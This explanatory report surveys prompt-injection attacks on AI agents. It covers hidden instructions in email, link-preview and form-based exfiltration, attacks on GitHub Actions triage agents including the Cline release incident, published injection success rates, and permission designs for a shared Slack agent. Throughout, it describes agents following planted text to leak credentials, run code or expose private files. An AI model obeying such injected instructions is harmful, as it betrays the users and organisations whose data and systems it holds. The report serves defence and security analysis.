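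When Salt Labs sent an email with a hidden instruction, Manus identified it as malicious and told the user. Salt Labs concluded that Manus had begun to follow the instruction before a safety mechanism interrupted it. The researchers next sent a harmless piece of JavaScript, written in an obscure notation that uses very few different characters. Manus ran the code on the server, apparently while trying to decode it for display, and warned the user afterwards.

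No private data left the system in this test, because the code was a basic statement that only proved it could run. Stealing data would have taken further steps, and an attacker's access would have depended on what that server could reach. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works, but TechRadar does not describe the repair.

The companies that found these flaws sell protection against them, or similar products, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger. The flaws were real, since the vendors fixed all four. But the researchers' demonstrations don't show that criminals had used the same methods.

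### Other ways out

Restricting which sites an agent or browser may contact doesn't help if an approved site accepts data from strangers. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack on Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one malicious email led the assistant to send out the content of dozens of others. The program allowed images from Google's document site, which also hosts Google Forms. A form saves whatever data arrives in its web address, so the attacker set one up to collect the emails. Superhuman has since fixed this.

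An agent that answers customers can leak data without contacting a website. PromptArmor gives the example of an agent that can read a company's internal wiki and reply to support tickets. A customer files a ticket containing an injected instruction, and the agent copies a confidential article into its reply, which the customer only has to open. A filter on web addresses wouldn't prevent this, and the owner can't block replies to customers because sending them is the agent's purpose.

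Link previews in chat apps are another way for data to leak. When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the service usually fetches the page to show its title and a picture. That request includes the full web address, just as a click would. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that an injected instruction can make an agent include a link to the attacker's site in its answer, with private data in the address. The chat service fetches the page as soon as the answer appears, so the attacker's site receives the data before the user can decide whether to click.

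Link previews can leak data even if the owner has removed the agent's web browser, because the chat service makes the request. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw's default Telegram setup was vulnerable, and that turning off link previews in OpenClaw's settings stopped the leak. Willison (2024) had already passed on a warning about this risk from the security researcher Johann Rehberger in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. Rehberger noted that apps can tell Slack not to preview the links they post.

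Even a read-only connector can leak private data. PromptArmor points out that a search tool sends its query to another company's server. Whoever runs that server can read any private data in the query, whatever the search returns.

An attack can also work through the person who asked for the summary. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 the security company Barracuda described real phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. In one example, the visible text tried to get the recipient to open a password-protected attachment, and the hidden text could make an assistant present the email as urgent if the recipient had overlooked it. In another, an invoice contained hidden instructions to add a false task about changing a supplier's bank details. An assistant with no permission to send anything could still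 cause a loss if an employee trusted its summary and paid. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

### How often current models follow injected text

Developers now publish success rates for these attacks in *system cards*, documents that report a model's test results. The rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether they can adapt to the model's responses.

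Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Its main comparison uses a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. The benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The attacks appear to be fixed, so the attacker doesn't adapt to the model being tested.

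Gray Swan also publishes the self-funded Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers some newer models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the tracker's results. VentureBeat gives figures for tests with an adaptive attacker or many more attempts, taken from the system cards of two earlier Claude models.

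| Model and setting | Attacker | One attempt | More attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, mixed tasks | Apparently fixed attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mixed tasks | Apparently fixed attacks | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | Apparently fixed attacks | – | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 different attacks | – | 2.3% | UA.News |
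| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan's tracker | – | 64.7% | Fakti |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 different attacks | – | 94.3% | UA.News |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Adaptive | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | – | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |

Gray Swan found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. Kimi and Nemotron are both open-weight, so an OpenClaw owner who switches to one of them to save money may be giving up most of this protection.

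The setting can affect how often attacks succeed as much as the model does. An attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 0.5% of single attempts in the mixed benchmark and on 7.03% in a coding environment where the attacker could adapt. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in one coding test but failed often when it worked through a graphical interface. None of these tests reproduces a support inbox, so an owner can't assume the lowest figure applies to their own agent.

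Opus 5 did best in a browser test with extra safeguards. Attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against the model alone, but according to The Space Lab, none succeeded in 129 scenarios with the safeguards on. The safeguards check what the model reads for injected text and review risky actions before the agent takes them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents this result as a possible solution to prompt injection, but notes that OpenAI has admitted the problem may never be fully solved.

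It is impressive that no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers also don't choose their attacks at random. In August 2026, Zenity Labs showed that emails, calendar invitations and links could make five AI browsers, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, act against their users' interests, as Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports.

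### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each of *n* messages independently succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For Opus 5 in the mixed benchmark, *p* is 0.002. The formula gives a 3.0% chance of success within 15 messages, 50% within 347 and 86% within 1,000. For Opus 4.8, *p* is 0.005, and an attacker reaches 50% after 139 messages. A single attempt is two and a half times as likely to succeed against Opus 4.8 as against the newer Opus 5, but an attacker could reach the same 50% chance against Opus 5 by sending about 200 more emails.

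The reported rates are lower than the formula predicts, and the gap is wider with more attempts. Opus 5's actual rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with a predicted 3.0%. At 17.8% per attempt, an attacker would be practically certain to beat Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts, but the actual rate was 78.6%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 4.7% for one attempt on that older model and 63% for 100, where independent attempts would give 99%.

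One likely reason is that the average hides large differences between situations. If 2% of messages compromise one setup in ten and none compromise the other nine, the average is still 0.2%, but even 1,000 messages to each setup would compromise only about 10% of the setups, not 86%. Most owners in this example are safe, but they have no easy way to find out whether theirs is the vulnerable setup.

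An attacker's attempts may also not be independent, because the attacker can use each refusal to improve the next attempt, as Radware's researchers did. A criminal could do this on their own ChatGPT account and send the victim's agent only the finished email. One message can also contain more than one attempt. The ShadowLeak email told the agent to keep trying, because OpenAI's restrictions blocked a request only some of the time.

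An attacker may not care which company falls victim. If each of 1,000 companies receives one email and the average success rate is 0.2%, the attacker can expect two successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If the companies all use the same model, though, the successes will probably cluster, with most versions of the email failing everywhere and an occasional one working at many companies at once.

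All this favours outsiders because email costs almost nothing to send. An employee who made 347 attempts through Slack would be doing so under her own name and risking her job. A stranger can open a new email account after each failure. Spam filters will stop some of the messages, and a warning like the one from Manus can alert an owner who reads it. Mascellino reports that Barracuda recommends watching for repeated injection attempts. This could expose an attacker who practises on the victim's own inbox, but it would do much less against one who has practised elsewhere and sends a single email.

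## Issues, pull requests and comments as triggers

The email attacks worked only after someone had the agent open the mail. On a code-hosting site, an outsider can also start the run. Anyone with a free GitHub account can open an issue in a public repository. If the owner has connected an agent to that event, the agent starts working with a stranger's text as input, in an environment that holds the repository's credentials.

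Daelman writes in *PromptPwnd*, a report by the security company Aikido, that maintainers (the people who run a software project) increasingly rely on automation because they receive more and more issues and pull requests. Letting these trigger an agent can save maintainers work, since the agent can label them, answer simple questions and suggest fixes.

### From an issue to a change in the repository

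Most of these agents run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automating work on a repository. The owner writes a *workflow*, a file that lists the events that start it and the steps to follow. GitHub carries out the steps on a *runner*, usually a temporary virtual machine. Programmers have long used workflows to test and publish software, so a runner may hold the repository's contents, a GitHub access token, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for other companies' services (Microsoft, 2026). GitHub calls the stored credentials *secrets*.

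Suppose a stranger opens an issue in the invented company's repository to report a broken login button. The new issue triggers a workflow, and GitHub starts a runner for it. The workflow builds a prompt from the issue's title and body and the company's instructions, such as "choose a label for this issue". The agent then uses whatever tools the workflow gives it, perhaps to add a label, post a comment or run a program. GitHub accepts the resulting changes because the run has a valid token, even though the stranger could not have made them directly.

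*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for the stranger's text to take effect. It can steer how the agent uses its own tools, or it can shape an answer that a later step of the workflow uses in a command. The paper's example of the second comes from OpenAI's repository for Codex, its coding agent. The agent had to return a list of labels, and a script then applied whatever the list contained. Taking away all the agent's tools blocks the first route but not the second. The damage is slight with labels, but it could be much worse if the script used the answer to decide which files to change.

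Leaving the issue's text out of the prompt doesn't help much either. Daelman found that an agent is also vulnerable when it fetches the issue itself.

The event determines whether the run can use the repository's secrets.

| Event | Who can cause it in a public repository | Repository secrets |
|---|---|---|
| New issue | Anyone with an account | Available |
| New comment | Anyone with an account | Available |
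| Pull request from a fork, with the `pull_request` event | Anyone with an account | Withheld |
| Pull request from a fork, with the `pull_request_target` event | Anyone with an account | Available |
| Timer | Nobody outside the project | Available |

Outsiders normally propose changes from a fork, which is their own copy of the repository. GitHub withholds secrets from these pull requests because the workflow may run the outsider's code. The `pull_request_target` event is for jobs that need secrets anyway. *GitInject* (2026), a study that attacked the workflows AI vendors publish, had to switch Google's Gemini workflow to this event because the run otherwise had no repository secrets to steal. Google documents the option alongside a security warning.

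GitHub has tightened the rules for `pull_request_target`. Since December 2025, the trigger has always used the version of the workflow on the repository's default branch, the main line of the code, according to adnanthekhan's *Copilot or Coconspirator*. That gives the owner more control over which steps run, but an agent in one of those steps still reads what the outsider wrote.

GitHub has no similar protection for issues and comments, presumably because they contain only text. A carefully written script treats that text as data, so strangers could safely trigger it. This became dangerous when owners replaced the script with a model that may follow instructions in the text.

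### What an actor check tests

GitHub records the account that caused each event, which it calls the *actor*. An actor check looks at this account before the agent starts. Anthropic's Claude Code action, a ready-made component that runs its coding agent in a workflow, has a built-in actor check. According to its security notes, only users with write access to the repository can trigger the action by default. Daelman reports that OpenAI's Codex action has the same default.

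Requiring write access is sensible, since someone who can already change the code gains less from tricking an agent into changing it. Repository owners can also write their own check on who can start the agent. OpenWrt, an open-source project for router software, has a workflow called *Claude Code Review* that starts the agent only if a comment on a pull request contains "/claude" and GitHub lists the commenter as an owner, member or collaborator.

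Until January 2026, the Claude Code action's check approved any account whose name ended in "[bot]", the ending GitHub gives to apps (RyotaK, 2026, *Poisoning Claude Code*). The action's developers seem to have assumed that a repository's administrator had installed the app. But anyone can create an app, install it on their own repository and have it open issues in any public repository. Only one of the action's two modes also checked that the actor was a person.

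The gap affected Anthropic's own repositories, including the one that holds the action's code. RyotaK showed that an attacker could have obtained a token to change that code, and every project using the action would then have run the altered version. He reported the flaw on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

An actor check, like OpenClaw's sender rules, tests only who may start a run, and the text that the agent reads can change after the check. *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes an attack in which an outsider opens a legitimate issue, waits for a maintainer to assign it to GitHub's Copilot agent, and immediately rewrites it, so the agent reads text that the maintainer didn't approve. RyotaK found that an attacker with a stolen token for editing issues could do this even to an issue that a maintainer had written. Anthropic's action now ignores issues and comments edited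 after the trigger.

The security company Tenable (2026) described a case in which the model had no chance to refuse. A maintainer's comment started the Claude Code action on an outsider's pull request. The action loaded a configuration file from the pull request and started the program named in it without asking for approval. That program could read all the workflow's secrets. Anthropic has fixed this too.

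### Outsiders' text in a run the owner started

Outside GitHub Actions too, the person who starts a run may not be the person who wrote the text the agent reads. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is the first-hand account of the attack on GitHub's official connector that Willison describes. In the demonstration, the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues in his public repository. The agent then opened a public pull request that listed his private projects, his plan to move to South America and his salary.

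An actor check would have passed, because the owner himself made the request. The desktop program that ran Claude asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. It also says GitHub couldn't fix this alone, because the connector's code worked as intended. Invariant Labs, which sells software that enforces rules on agents, suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session, among other measures. This rule would have prevented the theft, but it would also block legitimate work across repositories.

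Text from outsiders can also reach an agent through a feed that looks internal. In June 2026, the company Tenet Security showed this with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running programs. An error report can contain what a user typed or the web address they requested, so a programmer who asks an agent to fix the latest errors may be giving it the words of a stranger who never had to visit the code repository. An owner who restricts issues could easily overlook this, because the reports come from their own software.

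### When triage is open to everyone

An agent that sorts new issues needs to handle those from people other than the maintainers, so the Claude Code action has a setting that lifts the write-access requirement. Setting it to an asterisk lets any GitHub user trigger the agent. Anthropic marks the setting as "RISKY" in its security notes and recommends it only for workflows with "extremely limited permissions", such as labelling issues. But Anthropic's own example triage workflow used the asterisk, and RyotaK says many repositories inherited the problem from it.

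He argues that even the recommended use was unsafe. A token that can label issues can also edit or delete other people's issues. The run needs an Anthropic API key, which is worth stealing. The action also posted a summary of its work on a public page by default, and an attacker could trick the agent into including secrets in that summary.

Anthropic has since turned off the summary by default and blocked other ways of getting data out. RyotaK still advises against admitting everyone, and says he has reported around 50 flaws that let attackers bypass Claude Code's permission system.

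Daelman had described the general problem in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*, published in December 2025 (Underhill, 2025). His main example was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a coding agent, where a Gemini model sorted new issues. The run held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token. The agent could use only a few commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. Daelman's test issue contained an instruction to put the credentials in the issue's text, and the model did so.

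The short list of commands didn't protect the secrets, because it allowed the agent to edit issues, which anyone can read in a public repository. Daelman tested the attack on a private copy with test credentials, so the test shows that it worked but not that anyone had used it against Google. Google fixed the workflow within four days. Daelman says the same pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies but doesn't name them, and Aikido sells a scanner that looks for it.

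Microsoft later found injection attempts in real public repositories. One issue hid its instructions in a comment that browsers don't display but the model receives. Another posed as a feature request and led a bot to add malicious code to a documentation page and propose the change in a pull request. Someone would have had to merge the pull request before the code could harm visitors. The repository was a fork of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test which instructions worked.

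Microsoft also found a flaw in how the Claude Code action protected secrets. The action removed them from the environment where the agent ran commands, but the agent's tool for reading files worked outside that environment and could still reach them. In Microsoft's test, Claude read the API key and printed it in a slightly altered form, which GitHub's scanner for hiding recognised credentials missed. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May 2026, six days after the report.

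Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", which forbids the lethal trifecta and counts the ability to change things as external communication. A public triage agent has to read strangers' text and apply labels, so its tools must not have access to any secrets. But the runner needs a key to call the model, so the rule depends on a reliable barrier between that key and the agent's tools, and this barrier failed in Microsoft's test.

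### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its team added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of what followed, Rizwan (2026) says that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands. The agent's GitHub token only allowed it to read the code and write to issues.

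Those permissions were close to what Anthropic's notes recommend, but the shell access made them much less protective. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, shows how an attacker could use an issue to reach Cline's releases. GitHub keeps a cache of files that workflows reuse to save time, and the triage workflow shared its cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test version. Code running in the triage workflow could replace the legitimate cached files with altered ones. The nightly workflow would then load the altered files with access to the publishing tokens, which also worked for ordinary releases.

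Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran his code in every attempt. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, resisted attacks far better in the contest that OpenClaw's developers cite. But that result is an average over many different attacks, and Khan aimed one attack at one workflow. He could read the workflow's prompt and list of tools in the public repository, and rehearse on his own copy without alerting anyone. An attacker who targets a company's inbox usually has to guess the prompt and tools.

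Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and made three more attempts to reach Cline. When he published it on 9 February, Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry where it publishes its command-line program. The next day, an anonymous sender told Khan they had working Cline credentials. He passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had replaced all its credentials.

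On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line program, which stayed up for about eight hours. This version also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. OSV's security advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), gives the same date and describes the same change. Rizwan says that the rest of the package was identical to the previous release, that it contained no malicious code and that nobody took user data. The attacker could have used the same token to publish something far more harmful.

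The attack probably began with an issue, though this is not proven. Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before he made the flaw public. He calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the actor "reportedly" exploited prompt injection.

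Cline has removed its triage agents and says any future ones will have no shell access. Rizwan writes that giving a shell to a model that reads untrusted input amounts to giving one to every GitHub user. Cline's mistakes with the token made the outcome worse, but even a company that replaced its tokens correctly could have them stolen in the weeks before it learned of the flaw.

### How many repositories outsiders could exploit

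Two studies from 2026 measure how common these weaknesses are. In one, Wang and colleagues collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories that use AI components and built a program to trace outsiders' text from an event to a prompt or command. The program flagged 519 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed 496 as exploitable, about one for every 27 workflows. They had not seen 343 of these reported before. They gave priority to 187 when contacting maintainers and received 26 replies. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases by the time of writing.

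The researchers count a case as exploitable if an outsider can steer the agent against the maintainer's wishes. This includes making it apply the wrong label as well as making it run commands, so not all 496 cases could lead to an incident like Cline's.

They also examined 1,033 components from GitHub's marketplace and related searches, and found that only 21 offered a way to control who may start the agent. The number is low partly because 301 of the components used no language model and another 572 used one without giving it tools to act. The remaining 160 were agents, and at most 13% of them had such a control.

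*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) examines workflows in use and gives a more reassuring picture of actor checks. A search of about 197,000 active repositories in October 2026 found 9,265 agent workflows in 4,598 of them. Among workflows that start on an issue or comment, 85% restrict who can trigger them. This is compatible with the findings on the 21 components, because some of the most popular components have built-in checks and owners can add their own, as OpenWrt did.

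The same workflows do worse on permissions. Only 19% explicitly set permissions for the run's GitHub token, and the others rely on the repository's default. Relying on the default is risky because the token's permissions limit the damage if an outsider gets past the actor check or a maintainer starts the agent on an outsider's text. Actor checks are also less common in workflows that use `pull_request_target`, where they matter most. Only 55% of these 327 workflows restrict who can start them, which leaves about 150 that apparently any account could trigger with secrets available.

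Ogenrwot and colleagues warn that they read the workflow files but did not watch them run, and that their labels for actor checks are not a definitive security assessment. They also left out repositories with fewer than 300 commits, whose owners may be more or less careful than those in the sample. Agent use is growing, and they found agents in the history of 7.9% of repositories less than a year old, compared with 2.6% of older ones.

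Other platforms besides GitHub are affected. Daelman found the same pattern on GitLab, a competing code host. *Comment and Control* (2026) tests ways to hijack agents in templates for n8n, a general tool for automating office work.

### Instructions that Claude Tag refused

The best counter-evidence comes from Pluto Security, which tested Claude Tag in July 2026. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than the one in Cline's workflow. The researchers put harmless test instructions in Slack messages, issue bodies and repository documents, then asked for something ordinary, such as a summary. Claude followed none of these instructions. It pointed out that the text in the issues came from a tool, not from the person who had asked.

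When Claude Tag reads a Slack channel's history, its tool adds an instruction to treat the messages as data. The model still has to follow the instruction, but it doesn't have to work out which text came from the channel.

One test contained no obvious injection. According to the repository's documentation, bug reports should include details of the reporter's computer environment, which can contain secrets. The researchers asked Claude to run some failing tests and report the bug. Claude opened an issue with a proper description, left out the environment details and flagged the bug report template as an attempt to extract data. This was better than a plain refusal because the bug still got reported.

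The researchers also used CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude loads automatically from a connected repository. Claude followed a cosmetic rule in the file about how to begin its summaries and refused rules that told it to post in a channel or add a tracking tag. The refusals are encouraging, but whether a rule is followed depends on the model, and anyone who can change the file can try another wording.

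Pluto Security says that it tested a small set of instructions and that the model's behaviour is non-deterministic, so an instruction that failed might succeed on another attempt. It advises companies to assume that a well-made attack will eventually work. Pluto Security sells security products to companies that use AI, but its report that the attacks failed does not promote those products.

The tests can't show whether Opus 4.8 would have resisted the attack on Cline, because Khan's instruction imitated a technical error that the agent had to fix before it could continue, while most of Pluto Security's examples asked for an extra action unrelated to the task. Claude Tag's design would have limited the damage in either case. Its sandbox holds no credentials for the agent to print, and the agent can't change GitHub Actions, even if an administrator wants to allow it.

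## Whose permissions the agent uses

Claude Tag refused the harmful instructions in Pluto Security's tests, but an owner has to plan for an agent following one. The damage then depends on what the agent can open and change. An agent can use the permissions of the person asking, of its owner, or of its own account.

Anthropic's ordinary connectors, which people use in the Claude app, act as the person asking. Anthropic says Claude inherits each person's permissions from the connected service, so it can't open a file for Priya that she couldn't open herself. A contractor who has no access to the payroll can't get it by asking the agent, because the agent has only the contractor's access. An outsider can get more access by planting text in an email that the agent reads for Priya, since the agent then acts with her permissions. The connected service receives only her name. Strata, which makes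 identity software, notes that the access token Claude presents to its gateway identifies the user and not the agent, so the token doesn't show whether Priya or Claude made the request.

If an owner connects a personal login to a shared agent, the agent acts as the owner no matter who is asking. Anyone who can message the agent can then read the owner's files through it, and so can an outsider who manages to steer it with planted text. The service records all of this activity under the owner's name. An owner can set this up by accident. According to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), some of Claude Tag's connectors, such as the one for Google Drive, reuse the login of the administrator who connected them. Anthropic tells administrators to create a dedicated account for Claude in each service, because anyone in a channel where the connector applies can use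 that account through the agent.

An agent with a dedicated account has a service identity. Everyone allowed to direct the agent gets the same access. An outsider whose text the agent follows also gets that access, whichever employee started the run. Requests reach the service under the agent's account, without identifying the person who asked.

### The three designs as sets

Suppose the agent at the invented company works in a Slack channel with four people: a design contractor, Priya from support, Omar the programmer and Helen the finance director. The company keeps design files, a customer list, source code and payroll records. The agent's own account can open everything except the payroll records.

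A requester-aware system allows access only to what both the agent and the person asking may open. A shared service identity gives everyone who asks access to everything the agent may open.

| Person asking | R | A ∩ R | Extra access under a shared identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Design files | Design files | Customer list, source code |
| Priya | Design files, customer list | Design files, customer list | Source code |
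| Omar | Design files, source code | Design files, source code | Customer list |
| Helen | Design files, customer list, payroll | Design files, customer list | Source code |

Helen can't get the payroll through the agent in either system, which is inconvenient for her but protects the payroll. If the agent acted purely as the person asking, it would have all of R, and a malicious email it read for Helen could expose the payroll. The shared identity prevents this, but the same email could expose the source code if the agent read it for the contractor, so neither design is safer for every victim.

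A requester-aware system does better than both, but it doesn't stop prompt injection. If the agent follows an instruction in a customer's email while working for Priya, the customer can reach the design files and the customer list, because the system checks Priya's rights. The customer's own R is empty, but to apply it, the software would have to trace the action to the email rather than to Priya's request. The operating system in Hardy's story had the same problem with the compiler.

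The check also doesn't cover who reads the answer. Priya is allowed to see the customer list, so the system lets the agent fetch it. If the agent posts the list in the channel, the contractor can read it too. To prevent this, the system would have to restrict each answer to what everyone in the channel is allowed to see.

Administrators can avoid the run-time check by making A small. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (June 2026) suggests limiting a channel's access to what its least-privileged member may have. A is then contained in every member's R, so A ∩ R equals A for everyone. No member gains access by asking the agent, and its answers can't reveal anything that the other members couldn't already access.

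In the example, the contractor is the least-privileged member, so A shrinks to the design files. Removing the contractor doesn't help, because Priya may not see the source code and Omar may not see the customer list. Neither is less privileged than the other, so the administrator has to find the permissions that all the members share. Those still cover only the design files, which would make the agent nearly useless for support or programming.

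The company can avoid this by using more channels. The agent could have access to the customer list in a support channel with only Priya and Helen, and to the source code in a channel for programmers. But if Omar later joins the support channel, the agent keeps its access there, and Omar can ask for the customer list until an administrator notices and changes the settings.

### What happens when there is no requester

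Now suppose Priya schedules the agent to summarise the day's complaints every night. When the timer goes off, nobody is asking, so R is undefined and the system needs a rule for what to use instead of A ∩ R.

It can ignore R and allow all of A. The nightly job can then open the source code, which Priya can't open herself. It can treat R as empty, which makes A ∩ R empty, so the job can't open anything. Or it can store Priya's rights when she sets up the job, which limits the job to the design files and the customer list.

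Stored rights go out of date. If Priya moves to another department, a job that uses a copy of her old rights can still open the customer list. The system could look up her current rights each night instead, but then the job might fail when she changes departments, even though the company still needs the summary.

Anthropic has used two of these rules in different products. It says Claude Tag's scheduled routines run with the channel's access, not their creator's, whereas scheduled tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent, run under an individual user's account.

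### Why Anthropic gave the agent its own accounts

In June, Anthropic gave two reasons for not having Claude Tag act as the user in channels. The first is that the agent works autonomously, scheduling tasks for itself and responding to events long after the person who asked has logged off. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* describes it pursuing a project over hours or days.

The second is that several people may steer the same run. Anthropic gives the example of a channel where three engineers and a product manager are debugging together, and says that no one person's permissions would always be the right ones to apply.

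Autonomy is the stronger reason, because R is undefined when a run has no caller. But it justifies a service identity only for those runs. When Priya types a request, the system knows who she is and could check her rights.

Because several people can take part in a thread, the agent shouldn't use one person's permissions for everything in it. It could still check each request against the permissions of the person who made it. When Jordan asked what was still open before the launch and Sam added the vendor quotes, a system could have used Jordan's permissions for the first part and Sam's for the second. This would be harder than it sounds, because both results end up in the same conversation and the agent may combine them later.

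The service identity also lets an administrator cut off the agent's access in one place, without searching through dozens of employees' accounts. Tenable points out that the design constrains employees as well, because nobody can bring their own privileges to a task. The agent can write only in places an administrator has chosen.

### How a Claude Tag channel gets its access

Anthropic says what Claude can do in a channel "never changes based on who asked". Claude's abilities depend on the channel, so it may do more in response to the same request in an engineering channel than in a general one.

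Administrators give Claude access through bundles, which are named sets of connectors, code repositories and instructions. They can attach a bundle to all of Slack, to one workspace or to one channel. According to Anthropic, a channel gets everything in the bundles that apply to it. If two bundles contain a login for the same service, Claude uses the login from the more narrowly attached bundle and doesn't try the other if the service refuses the first.

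Bundles are additive, so a channel with a small bundle still inherits the repositories that apply to the whole workspace. To limit a channel to what its least-privileged member may see, an administrator has to keep the wider bundles small too.

The default settings don't encourage this. When an administrator adds the first login for a service from the main connectors page, Claude can immediately use it in every channel. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Tag*, from July 2026, found that the setup dialog also recommended the whole workspace over a single channel. In June, Anthropic said the teams that got the most out of Claude gave it generous access from the start, but also advised beginning with a few channels and extending access one grant at a time.

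A channel's name can also affect the agent's permissions. An administrator can attach a bundle to every channel whose name matches a pattern, such as names that begin with "inc-" for incidents. Anthropic warns that anyone who can rename a channel can move it into or out of the pattern. An employee tidying up the channel list might change the agent's permissions by accident.

Anthropic has also changed its description of which channels share an identity. In June it said that each private channel had its own identity, while public channels in a workspace shared one. Anthropic's *Identity token reference*, which describes how Claude identifies itself to some connected systems, says that an agent belongs to one Slack channel. The token names the company, the agent and usually the channel, but includes "no claims about the person behind the request". A company that runs a connected system can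 therefore treat two channels differently, but can't use the token to apply Priya's rights to her request.

### Direct messages

In one-to-one direct messages, Claude Tag normally acts through the user's own Claude account and connectors. Pull requests still appear under the Claude GitHub App, but Claude can work only with repositories the user has connected. In group direct messages, as in channels, Claude Tag uses the agent's service accounts.

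In July, Pluto Security tried to reach the service accounts through a direct message. Claude would not work until its researchers connected a personal Claude account, and they concluded that nobody could use a channel's logins by messaging Claude privately.

Newer documentation describes a different arrangement for people without a Claude account. Anthropic says that full members of the Slack workspace can message Claude directly for up to seven days, within spending limits, unless an administrator has restricted this. In these conversations, Claude runs under its own identity and has the same bundles that a new channel created by that member would have.

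This probably gives people little extra access, since they could create such a channel and ask there. But an administrator who has read only the July tests could wrongly assume that a private message never uses the company's shared logins.

### The side door into private files

The strongest security claim in Anthropic's June article is that a shared channel "can never become a side door into someone's private documents". The reasoning was that channels use no personal logins through which a colleague could reach someone's private files.

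The claim held only if administrators connected a dedicated account. If an administrator had used a personal Google login, which Tenable's description doesn't rule out, the channel gave indirect access to that administrator's documents.

Anthropic has since added personal connectors to channels, so Claude can now use a person's own permissions there by design. In Anthropic's example, someone asks in a channel for a free half-hour in their calendar. Claude shows that person a private prompt, and they can refuse, allow the task, or allow it and review every result before Claude posts it. If they allow it, Claude reads the calendar with their access.

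The user can save either form of consent for future tasks so that Claude doesn't ask again. Claude uses the channel's access for requests from anyone else in the thread. Routines never use personal connectors. Claude does the detailed work in a session that only the user can open. In this part of the product, Anthropic therefore links each request to one person, even when several people are writing in the thread.

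A colleague therefore can't get Claude to open Priya's calendar just by asking. Claude's answers to Priya's own requests can still expose her information, because everyone in the channel can read what Claude posts. Unless she has chosen to review every result, Claude checks for sensitive material, such as salaries, medical details and customer information, and holds back anything it flags. Anthropic calls this check "a screen, not a guarantee", and says the check doesn't take into account whether others in the channel have the same access as the user.

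A planted instruction could also arrive through a personal connector, for instance in a calendar invitation, and here too resisting it depends on the model. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can require people to review every result. No plan has a setting that turns off personal connectors in channels altogether, though an organisation can restrict individual services.

### Access that a member doesn't have

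Tenable's main objection is that nothing links the Slack user who mentions Claude to that user's own permissions in the connected service. Slack's own GitHub integration uses each person's GitHub login, so people see only the repositories they have access to. With Claude Tag, someone who can't open a repository on GitHub can still ask about its source code and get an answer.

Pluto Security identifies the same risk and advises administrators to assume that everyone in a channel can use every login attached to it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls the problem "authorization laundering" and notes that people join channels for visibility or convenience, not as members of an access-control group.

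Anthropic doesn't dispute the facts. Its June article says that a channel member without access to a repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings allow this. It calls the arrangement unusual but necessary for autonomous agents that work with several people. Its newer documentation says that Claude can summarise a document for someone whose own account can't open it.

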